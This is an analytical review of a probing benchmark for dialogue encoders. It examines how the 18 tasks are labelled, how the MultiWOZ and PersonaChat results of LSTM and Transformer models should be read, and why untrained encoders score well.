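Only one of Saleh and colleagues' eight probe tasks used text from the same source as the models' training conversations. Parthasarathi, Pineau and Chandar (2020), in *How To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, avoided that mismatch by training dialogue models on MultiWOZ and PersonaChat and building 18 probe tasks from the same two datasets. The tasks include, for example, predicting how many topics have come up and which details the user has given. In 2021 they presented a revised version at SIGDIAL, a conference on dialogue research. The two versions differ in several design details, some of which affect how the scores should be interpreted.

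Parthasarathi and colleagues compare their probe tasks to unit tests, which check a program's small components one at a time. They considered training the models directly on the probe tasks, but argued that the scores would then no longer measure how well a model generalises.

### What the tied judgements show

Their case for probes starts from a human evaluation in which judges compared responses from two training runs of the same model and declared a tie only about 35% of the time. They chose this model, an LSTM with attention that reads the history in both directions, because its BLEU score on MultiWOZ varied least between runs. They chose MultiWOZ over PersonaChat because responses in MultiWOZ vary less, which should have made ties more likely.

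The judges were crowdworkers who first had to take a short test with obvious answers. Of the 1,004 people who took it, 508 went on to supply judgements. The share of ties was similar in all three sets of judgements.

The 50,000 random samples of 200 responses add little to this. With a tie rate of 35%, the standard error for a sample of 200 is

√(0.35 × 0.65 / 200) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 percentage points. A sample with 50% ties would be more than four standard errors above the average, so it is no surprise that none turned up.

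The effect of a change of seed on an evaluation depends on how the other 65% of the judgements split. If they split evenly between the two runs, the evaluation correctly finds the runs equally good, even though the judges usually preferred one response to the other. If they split 45 to 20, a researcher could mistake the effect of a seed for a real improvement. Parthasarathi and colleagues report only the ties, which show that judges usually see a difference between two responses, but not that human evaluation ranks models unreliably.

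The preprint also concludes that generated text is a poor guide to what the encoder has stored. The tie study can't establish this, because it never compares the judgements with the contents of an encoder state. The stronger argument seems to be the preprint's more practical one, that rerunning a probe on many seeds costs much less than repeating a human evaluation for every seed.

### The tasks and their labels

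The table lists each task with the number of possible answers that Parthasarathi and colleagues report for it. The last column shows each task applied to the invented hotel booking from the first section, at the point where the user asks for a taxi to the railway station.

| Task | What the probe predicts | Possible answers | Label at the taxi request |
|---|---|---|---|
| UtteranceLoc | how far along the conversation is | 5 | one of five blocks |
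| RecentTopic | current topic | 8 | taxi |
| AllTopics | all topics so far | 8 | hotel, taxi |
| NumAllTopics | number of topics | 6 | 2 |
| IsMultiTopic | whether there has been more than one topic | 2 | yes |
| RecentSlots | slots in the latest message | 37 | taxi destination |
| NumRecentInfo | number of details in the latest message | 10 | 1 |
| RecentValues | values in the latest message | 1,060 | railway station |
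| AllSlots | all slots filled so far | 37 | hotel price range, area, day, length of stay, parking; taxi destination |
| NumAllInfo | number of details so far | 20 | 6 |
| AllValues | all values so far | 1,060 | cheap, north, Friday, two nights, yes, railway station |
| RepeatInfo | which details the user has repeated | 11 | none |
| NumRepeatInfo | how many recent details are repeats | 7 | 0 |
| ActionSelect | next database action | 32 | a taxi action |
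| EntitySlots | slots that the action needs | 29 | taxi destination |
| EntityValues | values that the action needs | 1,309 | railway station |
| WordCont | a word of medium frequency | 1,000 | PersonaChat only |
| PersonalInfo | keywords from a speaker's persona | 3,754 | PersonaChat only |

For UtteranceLoc, Parthasarathi and colleagues divide each conversation into five blocks of time, and the probe predicts which block the current utterance is in. If the blocks are fifths of the finished conversation, the label depends partly on the future. The fifth utterance, for example, would be near the end of a six-utterance conversation but in the second block of a twenty-utterance one, so even a perfect record of the history would not always determine the answer. Blocks with a fixed number of utterances would avoid this problem, but the published descriptions don't make clear which kind the researchers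 used.

MultiWOZ has seven domains, and the eighth topic label is probably for messages that belong to none of them, such as thanks. The four topic tasks overlap heavily, since anyone who knows all the topics also knows how many there have been and whether there has been more than one. An average over the whole suite therefore counts similar information several times.

A linear probe can still recognise each topic and fail to count them. Suppose that the number of topics, s, were a linear function of the encoder state. The probe could then count correctly by giving each candidate number k the score

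k·s − k²/2

This equals −(s − k)²/2 plus a term that does not depend on k, so it is highest for the k nearest to s. But the probe detects a taxi request whenever the state is on the right side of a boundary, and the distance from that boundary can vary a lot. Signals of such uneven size don't add up to a reliable count, so a probe can score low on counting even when the encoder state contains every topic.

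Parthasarathi and colleagues built the labels for details supplied by the user from the slots and values in MultiWOZ. They used 37 slot labels, while Budzianowski and colleagues counted 24 slots in the dataset. They used only 1,060 values, fewer than a quarter of the 4,510 in the original count, so the probe for values has fewer possibilities to distinguish than that count suggests.

The labels standardise the user's wording. In an example from the preprint, the user asks for a "low-price" hotel and the labelled value is "cheap". The probe has to map different phrasings to one label, so recovering the exact word from the encoder state isn't enough.

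The repeat tasks concern a relation between messages. If the user had asked for a taxi from "the hotel in the north", the area would presumably count as a repeated detail. Most messages probably repeat nothing, in which case a probe can score well on NumRepeatInfo by nearly always predicting zero.

In the next-action tasks, the preprint labels the low-price hotel request "Hotel-recommend", with price as the slot and "cheap" as the value. The clerk recommends hotels, but the 2021 paper describes these tasks both as predicting a database query and as predicting the user's dialogue act. If the labels record the clerk's next step, some errors are unavoidable, because one clerk might recommend a hotel where another would first ask about the area.

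**PersonaChat.** The PersonalInfo probe has to predict the words in a persona, excluding very common ones such as "the". For the fact "I like to ski", the labels would include "ski", even if the speaker never mentions it. It is unclear whose persona this is, because the 2021 paper refers to the user's persona in its list of tasks but to the model's own in the text.

WordCont is similarly ambiguous. Parthasarathi and colleagues introduce it as a test for a word in the history, but in discussing the results they refer to words in the target response. The first version would test what the encoder has retained, and the second how well its state predicts the reply. The preprint mentions 500 candidate words, each occurring 1,000 to 3,000 times in the dataset, whereas the 2021 paper gives 1,000 classes.

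Several smaller inconsistencies are easier to resolve. The 2021 paper gives the number of tasks as 17 but lists 18. It also counts 12 information tasks in one place and 13 in another, so the lower total probably leaves out PersonalInfo. In the key to its task list, UtteranceLoc uses only PersonaChat, while WordCont and PersonalInfo use both datasets, but the results show UtteranceLoc on both and the other two only on PersonaChat. The preprint's key matches the results, so the explanations of the symbols probably got mixed up in revision. That leaves 16 tasks for MultiWOZ and three for PersonaChat, with UtteranceLoc in both groups. The list also marks AllTopics as having a single answer, which must be wrong if "hotel, taxi" is a possible label.

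### Encoders, checkpoints and probes

Parthasarathi and colleagues trained five models on each dataset for 25 epochs (passes through the training data). The plain LSTM and the LSTM with attention have 11 million parameters each. The HRED has 12 million, as does the bidirectional LSTM, which adds the states from its two reading directions. The Transformer has 41 million, although only two of its four layers belong to the encoder.

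They ran the probes on three checkpoints, or saved versions, of each model. The first is the untrained encoder, which shows how much a probe can recover from the architecture and random weights alone. The second has the best BLEU score on the validation conversations, and the third comes from the end of the last epoch. They also tried choosing the checkpoint by three other measures of the generated text, and found no meaningful correlation between the measure and the probe scores.

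The probe is logistic regression from the software library scikit-learn, with default settings except for a limit of 250 iterations, or rounds of adjustments to the weights. Fitting stops at that limit even if more rounds would improve the probe. The Transformer's states have 512 numbers and the LSTM's have 256, so for the 37 slots, the Transformer's probe has 18,981 adjustable numbers and the LSTM's has 9,509.

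The default settings also penalise large weights, so the scale of the encoder states matters. If one encoder stores a property in numbers ten times smaller than another's, its probe needs weights ten times larger, and the penalty, which grows with the square of the weights, becomes a hundred times as large. In a two-dimensional projection, the trained Transformer's states covered a range about 40 times as wide as those of the recurrent models. The penalty would therefore affect the recurrent models' probes more. The iteration limit could affect the Transformer's probes more, because fitting on widely spread inputs can be slow. Parthasarathi and colleagues mention no rescaling that would prevent either effect.

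A more serious problem is that the 2021 paper attributes its main MultiWOZ scores to logistic regression, when they seem to come from a small neural network. In the preprint, Parthasarathi and colleagues report results for each probe separately, and the 2021 scores match the neural network's apart from rounding and one or two small differences. The PersonaChat scores do come from logistic regression. Both probes rank the architectures in broadly the same order, but they can give untrained encoders very different scores. For the current topic, the untrained LSTM scores 18.6 with logistic regression and 35.9 with the neural network.

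This affects how Parthasarathi and colleagues grade the difficulty of the tasks. They call a task easy if untrained recurrent encoders average above 50 on it, medium between 25 and 50, and hard below 25, so the grades reflect only how much a probe gets from random weights. The logistic regression scores reproduce their published averages for each group, with four easy, four medium and eight hard tasks. Using the neural network's scores would move five of the eight hard tasks to medium, including the current topic, on which the trained LSTMs score higher than on any other MultiWOZ task.

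### Three seeds and an undefined spread

Each score is an average over three seeds, followed by a figure for the spread between them. This figure is very unlikely to be a standard deviation in F1 points, as readers would normally assume. Many of the spreads are 0.00, which would require three separately trained models to get almost exactly the same score.

The HRED results suggest that the spreads printed in the preprint are almost certainly variances. After the last epoch, HRED's score for UtteranceLoc is 37.22 ± 10.39. Three runs scoring 0, 55.8 and 55.8 would average 37.2. With scores on a scale from 0 to 1, their variance (the square of the standard deviation) would be 0.104, or 10.4 when multiplied by 100. Runs of 0, 58.5 and 58.5 would similarly match the NumRecentInfo score of 39.03 ± 11.42. One of the three HRED runs therefore seems to have failed completely.

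On this reading, a spread of 0.05 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. That still supports the claim that probe scores change little between seeds, except for the HRED, whose averages combine two working runs with a failed one. A score of zero on a question with five possible answers is strange, because always choosing the same block would normally be right sometimes. The fault could be in the probe, the scoring or the encoder.

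### Only the last hundred tokens

Parthasarathi and colleagues gave every model only the last 100 tokens of the history, to keep training uniform. MultiWOZ conversations average between 13 and 14 utterances of about 13 words each, so 100 tokens cover seven or eight utterances. In a typical conversation of 14 utterances, the model responds to seven user messages. By the fifth, the history is about 117 words long, so the last three histories are missing the start of the conversation.

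If the hotel booking continued to that length, the history before the final response would have 13 utterances and about 169 words. The cut would remove the first five utterances and a little of the sixth. That would include all three user messages described earlier, along with the price range, area, day, length of stay, parking and taxi destination.

The labels for AllSlots still include those details, because they come from annotations of the whole conversation, and Parthasarathi and colleagues don't describe cutting the labels to match. Suppose the user has filled four more slots since then, making ten in total. A probe that identifies those four perfectly and predicts nothing else has a precision of 100% and a recall of 40%, so its F1 score is 57.1, and a better encoder could not recover the text that was cut from its input.

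The real loss is probably smaller than in this example. Clerks often repeat details when they confirm a booking. A probe can also guess some missing slots from the others, because a user who has given a length of stay has usually also named a day. Values are harder to guess this way, because knowing that the user specified an area doesn't reveal that it was the north.

AllTopics, NumAllTopics, IsMultiTopic, AllValues and NumAllInfo have the same problem, and so do the repeat tasks when the first mention of a detail falls outside the last 100 tokens. The problem with UtteranceLoc is that every shortened history has the same length, so the encoder can't use length to tell the ninth utterance from the thirteenth. It has to rely on clues in the text, such as a booking reference or a goodbye.

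Shortening the input has little effect on questions about the latest message, because that message is at the end. A lower score for AllSlots than for RecentSlots is therefore not enough to show that an encoder forgets earlier details. Comparisons between architectures are safer, since all five models received the same shortened text. To measure how much information the encoder itself loses, a researcher could train a strong classifier directly on those 100 tokens and use its score to estimate the highest score possible.

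## What the LSTM and Transformer encoders scored on length, topics, slots and persona

On MultiWOZ, training raised the LSTM encoders' probe scores on almost every task and lowered the Transformer's on 14 of 16. Parthasarathi and colleagues concluded that recurrent encoders might preserve task information better than Transformers. The trained LSTMs mostly scored higher than the trained Transformer. But an untrained Transformer beat every trained LSTM at recovering the topics, slots and values of the whole history, and the trained Transformer's deficit is much smaller in the appendix than in the main results.

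### Scores on MultiWOZ

Each cell gives the F1 score of the untrained encoder, followed by the score at the checkpoint with the best BLEU. These are the 2021 paper's main results and seem to come from the neural-network probe.

| Property | Task | LSTM with attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | UtteranceLoc | 46.5 → 58.0 | 51.2 → 32.0 |
| Topics | RecentTopic | 35.3 → 89.0 | 80.3 → 31.7 |
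| | AllTopics | 45.1 → 74.3 | 81.2 → 50.4 |
| | NumAllTopics | 70.3 → 76.9 | 77.6 → 73.5 |
| | IsMultiTopic | 80.1 → 82.1 | 82.8 → 81.7 |
| Latest message | RecentSlots | 39.1 → 66.5 | 45.6 → 29.6 |
| | RecentValues | 30.8 → 41.1 | 30.6 → 25.3 |
| | NumRecentInfo | 41.4 → 63.4 | 47.5 → 37.8 |
| Whole history | AllSlots | 30.2 → 52.0 | 62.9 → 22.8 |
| | AllValues | 12.6 → 18.7 | 39.6 → 5.6 |
| | NumAllInfo | 7.0 → 29.2 | 27.3 → 7.3 |
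| Repeats | RepeatInfo | 64.2 → 64.5 | 70.4 → 72.2 |
| | NumRepeatInfo | 69.0 → 67.0 | 73.3 → 75.9 |
| Next action | ActionSelect | 28.7 → 56.9 | 38.5 → 7.8 |
| | EntitySlots | 28.0 → 42.6 | 30.3 → 23.3 |
| | EntityValues | 19.6 → 29.1 | 19.7 → 12.2 |

The current topic produced both the largest gain, 53.7 points for the LSTM with attention, and the largest loss, 48.6 points for the Transformer. The plain and bidirectional LSTMs ended at 88.6 and 89.0, so the result for the LSTMs is about as reliable as three seeds allow.

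The Transformer's 31.7 is much less certain, because the published spread is 5.3. If the spreads are variances, as the HRED results suggest, the standard deviation here is 23 points. Three runs at 5, 45 and 45 would fit these figures, as would one at 58 and two at about 18. In both cases every run is far below 89, but the average doesn't describe a typical run.

The LSTM encoder scored 46.5 on conversation length before training and 58.0 after, a gain of 11.5 points. If the five blocks are about equally common, random guessing would score around 20, so even the trained Transformer's 32.0 reflects some information about position.

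Slots were much easier to recover than values. The trained LSTM with attention scored 52.0 on all slots so far and 18.7 on all values. A probe that correctly named one of ten values and predicted nothing else would score 18.2. In the hotel booking, a probe might recover from the state that the user had given a price range, but not that it was "cheap". Part of the difference arises because there are many more possible values than slots.

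Scores were higher for the latest message than for the whole history, at 66.5 against 52.0 for slots and 41.1 against 18.7 for values. The cut to 100 tokens could explain some or all of this gap.

Training lowered the Transformer's score on the next database action from 38.5 to 7.8, while the LSTM with attention roughly doubled its score to 56.9. The Transformer's drop is surprising because the clerk's next action should matter for the clerk's next utterance, and the Transformer had the highest BLEU score of the five models for generating that utterance.

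Adding attention to the LSTM made little difference to its probe scores, which changed by at most 3.2 points on any task at the best-BLEU checkpoint. There is no sign in these scores that the plain LSTM stores more in its final state than the LSTM with attention, even though the plain LSTM's decoder receives nothing else.

### The failed HRED run and the tasks it could still answer

The HRED averaged 50.1 on the current topic (spread 20.5), 46.6 on all topics so far (spread 16.9) and 34.4 on the next action (spread 9.3). If the run that seems to have failed scored zero on the current topic, the other two averaged about 75, which is below the other LSTMs but well above the Transformer. On the same assumption, the other two would have averaged 58 on UtteranceLoc, the same as the LSTM with attention.

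On RepeatInfo, however, the HRED scored 71.0 with a spread of only 0.1. The failed run must have scored about as well as the other two, so a probe can apparently score around 70 on this task from a state that contains almost nothing useful.

The logistic regression scores in the preprint by Parthasarathi and colleagues support the same conclusion. The untrained HRED scored 0.0 on the current topic, all slots and all values, but 72.2 on RepeatInfo. No other encoder, trained or untrained, beat that by more than 0.6 points with the same probe. The probe probably learned to always predict that nothing was repeated. The neural-network probe scored lower, at 64.5, on the LSTM with attention, presumably because it predicted some repeats incorrectly.

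IsMultiTopic, listed as IsMultiTask in the results tables, has a similar problem. Training changed the score of the LSTM with attention by 2.0 points and that of the Transformer by 1.1. The untrained HRED scored 84.2, level with the best trained encoder. With logistic regression as the probe, it scored 85.1, although the probe could not identify a single current topic from the same states.

The make-up of MultiWOZ suggests why. Budzianowski and colleagues report 3,406 conversations with one domain, averaging 8.93 turns, and 7,032 with several, averaging 15.39 turns. The share of turns that belong to conversations with several domains is therefore

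(7,032 × 15.39) / (7,032 × 15.39 + 3,406 × 8.93) ≈ 0.78

If each history had the label of its whole conversation, always answering "yes" would be right 78% of the time. Its F1 score would be about 88 if F1 were calculated only for the "yes" class, but it isn't clear whether the researchers calculated it that way. Labels based on the topics so far would make "yes" less common. Either way, scores between 80 and 86 are hard to distinguish from those of a constant answer.

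The failed HRED run lowered that model's average on IsMultiTopic to 73.2, so the task can detect some failures, but it can't distinguish a good encoder from a mediocre one. It would have been more useful with equal numbers of one-topic and several-topic histories in the test set, and with a published score for always giving the most common answer, which Saleh and colleagues had included for their tasks.

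### Scores on PersonaChat

Each cell again gives the untrained score and the score at the best-BLEU checkpoint, here with logistic regression.

| Encoder | UtteranceLoc | WordCont | PersonalInfo |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 40.2 → 52.2 | 46.9 → 40.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| LSTM with attention | 39.9 → 54.1 | 47.2 → 43.8 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 37.0 → 57.2 | 43.5 → 39.7 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| HRED | 1.2 → 10.8 | 51.7 → 51.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
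| Transformer | 53.0 → 40.7 | 35.9 → 46.2 | 2.4 → 0.0 |

For length, the pattern resembles the one on MultiWOZ, with the LSTMs gaining from training and the Transformer losing, but it depends on the probe. With the neural-network probe, the trained Transformer scored 51.8 on UtteranceLoc and the trained LSTM with attention scored 49.7. The untrained Transformer scored 64.0, higher than the best trained LSTM, at 59.1.

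WordCont is the only PersonaChat task on which training helped the Transformer, and Parthasarathi and colleagues took the improvement as a strength of the architecture. They suggested that attention prevents the loss of specific information by spreading the encoded histories over a larger space, while recurrence compresses them.

The HRED's scores make that interpretation doubtful. It had the highest WordCont score in every condition, even when it scored near zero on position. In the preprint, three of the four ways of choosing a checkpoint gave an HRED that scored 0.00 on UtteranceLoc and 51.97 on WordCont. The neural-network probe also reached 51.97 on the HRED.

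The two probes may have the same score because both always predicted the same label. About 52% of the histories would then have that label, perhaps because they contain none of the candidate words. This is more plausible than two different probes reaching the same score from partial information about words. If both probes did always predict that label, no encoder did better than a constant answer, and the Transformer's rise from 35.9 to 46.2 means only that its probe made fewer wrong predictions.

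The encoders failed most clearly on persona, where every trained encoder scored zero after rounding. The highest unrounded score was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 100. With the neural-network probe, the best trained encoder, the bidirectional LSTM, scored only 1.4. The untrained Transformer scored highest at 2.4, the score a probe would get by finding 1.2% of the persona keywords with no false predictions. Parthasarathi and colleagues called the result surprising and cautioned that the task isn't very specific to personal information.

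### BLEU and the three levels of difficulty

On MultiWOZ, the Transformer had a BLEU score of 29.4, the HRED had 12.2, and the other three LSTMs had between 15.5 and 15.8. On PersonaChat, the Transformer had 7.9 and the other models had between 3.9 and 4.5. By this measure the Transformer produced much better responses, although it had nearly four times as many parameters.

Parthasarathi and colleagues concluded that how well a model predicts tokens cannot be used to measure how well it understands a conversation. That seems right as a warning, but the evidence for a mismatch comes almost entirely from the Transformer. The three ordinary LSTMs have nearly equal BLEU scores and nearly equal probe scores, and the HRED is low on both. Five models, three of them almost interchangeable, are too few to establish how BLEU and probe scores are related in general.

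To make the models easier to compare, the preprint averages scores across the tasks at each level of difficulty. The table below gives these averages, which come from logistic regression probes, and adds averages for the untrained encoders, computed from the preprint's individual scores.

| Encoder | Easy (4 tasks) | Medium (4 tasks) | Hard (8 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 77.2 → 77.6 | 33.6 → 65.7 | 13.8 → 44.4 |
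| Transformer | 77.3 → 77.2 | 56.1 → 43.3 | 42.3 → 24.4 |

The two tasks on repeats, NumAllTopics and IsMultiTopic, are the easy ones. Training and architecture each changed their average score by less than half a point, which fits the idea that the probes mostly give the most common answer. Equal scores on these tasks are no reason to think that the Transformer and the LSTM encode the information equally well.

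The trained models differ clearly on the medium and hard tasks, by 22 and 20 points. But the difficulty grades are based on untrained recurrent encoders. A probe on the untrained Transformer scored 80.1 on the current topic, which would make it an easy task for that encoder. Scores also vary widely within the hard group. The LSTM with attention averaged 44.4 on the group, with 89.9 on the current topic and 12.8 on all values. The figure of 23.7 published after that average presumably measures the differences between tasks, since scores vary much less between seeds.

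### What the untrained Transformer could match

The table compares the untrained Transformer with the best trained LSTM on each task, again at the best-BLEU checkpoint and with both probes. It omits the HRED because its run failed.

| Task | Probe | Untrained Transformer | Best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllTopics | neural network | 81.2 | 77.4 |
| AllTopics | logistic regression | 83.6 | 78.1 |
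| AllSlots | neural network | 62.9 | 56.0 |
| AllSlots | logistic regression | 65.2 | 55.0 |
| AllValues | neural network | 39.6 | 20.0 |
| AllValues | logistic regression | 46.6 | 15.1 |

The bidirectional LSTM is the best LSTM in each row. On values, a probe on an untrained encoder scored two to three times as high as a probe on the best trained LSTM.

Across the 16 tasks in the main results, the trained LSTM with attention averaged 57.0, the untrained Transformer 53.7 and the trained Transformer 36.8. The LSTM did better than the untrained Transformer on the current topic, the latest message and the next action, but the untrained Transformer scored 7 to 21 points higher on the topics, slots and values of the whole history.

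"Preserve" is an odd word for what the LSTMs do if it means keeping what the user said earlier, because a model with random weights and an average over the words both did that better. The trained LSTM's state seems to record what the user wants at the moment better than it records the rest, which may well be what a model needs for the next response.

The untrained Transformer shows that the architecture, even after averaging, can give a probe plenty of information about the history. The trained Transformer's scores were therefore lowered by training, or by how training changed the states that the probe received. This does not refute the comparison between trained models, because nobody would use an untrained Transformer to hold a conversation.

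### Two sets of scores for the same Transformer

The trained Transformer scored much higher in the appendix of the 2021 paper than in the main results. Its score on all slots is 22.8 in the main table and 40.4 in the appendix, although both tables are for the checkpoint with the best BLEU. The appendix scores match the preprint's results for logistic regression, so most of the difference comes from the choice of probe.

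The appendix also gives scores for checkpoints chosen by other measures, including ROUGE-F1, which, like BLEU, measures word overlap between a response and a reference. (It is unrelated to the probe's F1 score.) The next table shows how the comparison changes with the probe and the checkpoint. Each cell lists the LSTM with attention first and the Transformer second.

| Task | Neural network, best BLEU | Logistic regression, best BLEU | Logistic regression, best ROUGE-F1 |
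|---|---|---|---|
| UtteranceLoc | 58.0 / 32.0 | 57.6 / 39.5 | 58.1 / 39.9 |
| RecentTopic | 89.0 / 31.7 | 89.9 / 57.1 | 89.3 / 67.4 |
| AllTopics | 74.3 / 50.4 | 75.3 / 64.4 | 75.2 / 71.1 |
| RecentSlots | 66.5 / 29.6 | 67.4 / 30.1 | 66.7 / 33.4 |
| AllSlots | 52.0 / 22.8 | 53.1 / 40.4 | 52.6 / 51.2 |
| AllValues | 18.7 / 5.6 | 12.8 / 10.4 | 12.5 / 18.0 |
| ActionSelect | 56.9 / 7.8 | 60.1 / 15.4 | 60.0 / 20.2 |
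| Average of all 16 tasks | 57.0 / 36.8 | 58.0 / 42.3 | 57.9 / 45.7 |

The LSTM's scores hardly change, except on values. The Transformer's average rises by almost nine points from the first column to the last, and it trails the LSTM by 12.2 points instead of 20.1. On all slots, the gap shrinks from 29.2 points to 1.4.

The first two columns should differ only in the probe. On all slots, logistic regression scored 40.4 from the Transformer's states, while the neural network scored 22.8, the figure in the main table. A neural network can represent at least as complicated a rule as logistic regression, so the lower score understates the information in the states, probably because the neural network was harder to train on them.

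On all values, the Transformer is ahead in the last column, at 18.0 against 12.5. This 5.5-point lead is weak evidence because, if the published spread is a variance, the Transformer's three runs had a standard deviation of 8 points.

Other differences hold for every probe and checkpoint in this table. The LSTM with attention remained more than 30 points ahead on the slots in the latest message and about 40 or more ahead on the next action. It had the higher score on 14 of the 16 tasks in each of the first two columns and on 12 in the last. So the claim that the trained LSTMs gave better probe scores holds for the latest message and the next action, but for the slots and values of the whole history it depends on choices the researchers could reasonably have made differently.

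One of the alternative measures for choosing a checkpoint was how similar its responses were to the reference responses, judged by averaged vectors from BERT, a pre-trained language model. Using the checkpoints with the highest similarity reversed the ranking on 8 of 16 tasks, with the Transformer beating the LSTM with attention. On the current topic, for example, the Transformer scored 58.4 and the LSTM with attention scored 42.7.

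This reversal looks like an artifact of how the encoders were selected. The LSTM's 42.7 has a spread of 16.8, and two runs at 19 and one at 90 would reproduce both figures. Scores of 19 and 90 are almost exactly what the untrained and trained LSTM got with logistic regression. Combining two untrained scores with one trained score also reproduces the averages and spreads for all slots and for the next action. The selection measure therefore seems to have picked an encoder that had learned almost nothing in two of the three runs. Parthasarathi and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the results did not differ under other selection measures, which is hard to reconcile with these scores.

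### How the claim has fared since

In their 2023 study, Li and colleagues reported the conclusion more simply, as a finding that recurrent dialogue models perform better than Transformer-based ones. They also objected that a shallow classifier can't make full use of what an encoder stores, and that such studies don't carry over to large dialogue models.

Their own small Transformer illustrates the objection, because the order of its word embeddings and encoder state changed with the probe. The embeddings beat the encoder state on six of seven tasks with an ordinary two-layer probe, but on none with a more elaborate probe that also retrained the decoder. The margins were small, though, and retraining the decoder gives the probe a lot of capacity of its own.

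*Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) describes modern recurrent models as weaker than Transformers at verbatim recall. In a synthetic test in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026), a Transformer recalled up to ten items, the largest number tested, with at least 99% accuracy. Models with a fixed-size state recalled between one and nine items at that accuracy. The test measures the models' answers, not what a probe can read from an averaged state, so it doesn't directly contradict the 2021 scores. But it does make those scores a poor basis for a general rule that recurrence preserves more information.

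*S0 Tuning* (2026) reports a probing result more favourable to recurrence, from a pre-trained hybrid model with both recurrent and attention layers. Logistic regression read task-relevant information about programming problems slightly better from the recurrent state than from the residual stream, the vector that each layer updates and passes on. It scored 0.93 on the recurrent state and 0.90 on the residual stream, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because both come from the same network, the result doesn't show whether a recurrent or an attention-based model would do better alone.

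## Why a trained Transformer scored below an untrained one, and why persona scored zero

Training improved the Transformer's responses but lowered its scores on 14 of 16 probe tasks, and no trained encoder gave a usable score for persona. The untrained Transformer probably scored well because its probe received an average over words, which works as a rough word count even with random weights. The drop during training has several possible causes, which the published scores only partly separate. The persona result may come from the scoring of thousands of rare labels. Apart from the explanation that Parthasarathi and colleagues give, these are inferences from the experimental set-up.

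### Compact states and spread-out states

Parthasarathi and colleagues attribute the difference to how each architecture transforms its input. A recurrent network multiplies its state by the same weights at every word and passes the result through functions such as tanh, which keeps every number between −1 and 1. They argue that this confines the states to a small, regular region and helps the model find structure in a small dataset. They also argue that attention spreads the states over a much larger region, which lets the model retain the details it needs to predict words but makes it harder to form general categories from few conversations.

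Their evidence is a set of two-dimensional plots made with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the states vary most. Each history is a point plotted along the first two directions. In the preprint, Parthasarathi and colleagues estimate that the range of the Transformer's states was about 100 times that of the recurrent models' states before training and about 40 times after training. They caution that such a plot is not an accurate guide to the original space.

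In these comparisons, wider states went with higher scores, the opposite of what we would expect if spreading out made information harder to read. The untrained Transformer had the widest states and the highest scores of any untrained encoder for topics and slots. During training, its states contracted and its scores fell, while the LSTMs' states spread out and their scores rose.

The range of the states is also a poor measure of the information they contain. Multiplying every number by 40 makes the plot 40 times as wide without changing that information. A standard Transformer encoder ends by rescaling each word's vector so that its numbers are typically around 1 in size, while the outputs of an untrained LSTM stay close to zero, so much of the difference in range exists before either model is trained.

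### An average of random vectors works as a word count

Suppose that every word has a random vector. If v_w is the vector for word w, c_w the number of times it occurs and n the length of the history, the average is

m = (1/n) Σ_w c_w v_w

A linear probe can detect "cheap" by taking the dot product of m and the vector for "cheap", which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. Let each vector have length 1 and contain 512 numbers, and let the history consist of 100 different words. "Cheap" then contributes 1/100, or 0.01. Two random vectors of this size have a dot product of around 1/√512 ≈ 0.044, positive or negative, so the other 99 words largely cancel out. They leave noise of around

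√99 × 0.044 / 100 ≈ 0.0044

The signal is about 2.3 times the noise, so the probe would often be right about a word that occurs once. It would do better on a word that occurs twice, or on a topic that several words point to. The ratio drops to 1.6 with 256 numbers per vector, the size of the LSTM's state.

Each layer of the untrained Transformer adds its output to its input, so the original word vectors and positional encodings largely pass through. The average of the positional encodings depends only on the number of words, so it would help a probe judge the length of any history shorter than the 100-token limit.

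In a random LSTM, early words fade. At each step, the forget gate multiplies the old contents of the cell by a number between 0 and 1, which is close to one half when the weights are small and random. About 3% of the contribution of "cheap" to the cell is left after five more words, 0.1% after ten, and about one millionth after twenty. The recurrent weights also carry some content forward, but that fades quickly too. In the average, "cheap" has the same weight wherever it occurs.

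Parthasarathi and colleagues describe averaging only for the Transformer, so the recurrent models' probes presumably received the last state. If so, the untrained Transformer should lead slightly on the latest message and by much more on the whole history. It led the untrained LSTM with attention by 6.5 points on the slots in the latest message and by 32.7 points on all slots so far.

The bidirectional LSTM provides another check because one of its two networks reads the history backwards and finishes at the first word. If the probe received the sum of the two final states, early details should be easier to recover than with a forward-only LSTM, and recent ones harder. Before training, the bidirectional model scored 36.7 on all slots, while the forward-only LSTM with attention scored 30.2. On the slots in the latest message, they scored 35.3 and 39.1 respectively. The logistic regression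 scores differ in the same directions.

### Random encoders outside dialogue

Untrained encoders had already done surprisingly well elsewhere. *No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) compared two trained sentence encoders with several random ones, all of which used pre-trained word vectors. The best random encoder for each task scored, on average, 1.7 points below InferSent, which was trained on labelled sentence pairs. It scored 0.4 points above SkipThought, which takes about a month to train but was at a disadvantage because it used older word vectors.

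They also ran the probing tasks of Conneau and colleagues. The table gives percent accuracy on two of them: identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contains, and detecting whether two neighbouring words have swapped places. Guessing would score about 50 on the second task.

| Encoder | Sentence vector | Word content | Swapped words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random projection of word vectors | pooled over words | 97.1 | 49.8 |
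| Random bidirectional LSTM | pooled over words | 94.1 | 55.2 |
| InferSent | pooled over words | 93.5 | 57.3 |
| SkipThought | last state | 79.9 | 69.4 |

The encoder that scored best on word content was untrained and ignored word order. SkipThought, the only encoder here that uses the last state, scored worst on word content and best on word order. The last state is only one possible reason, because SkipThought also differs from the others in its training and word vectors. Still, a random, pooled encoder can clearly outscore a trained one when the task depends mostly on which words occur, as naming the topics and slots in a conversation does.

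An untrained dialogue encoder's word vectors are random too, and Wieting and Kiela tested that case separately. Pooling random vectors of 4,096 numbers scored up to 85.0% on classifying questions by type, while a random LSTM scored at most 80.2%. With 300 numbers per vector, pooling reached 72.4%, so part of the untrained Transformer's advantage over the LSTMs may come from its larger vectors.

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) examines how a probe gets so much from random states. The probes labelled each word's part of speech from an LSTM's state at that word. When they were trained on all of the roughly 50,000 labelled sentences, the untrained LSTM scored only about 3 points below the best trained model. When they were trained on 1% of the sentences, the untrained LSTM's first layer gave 74.5% accuracy, while the best trained model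 still reached 94.8%. Always choosing each word's most frequent label gave 81.8%.

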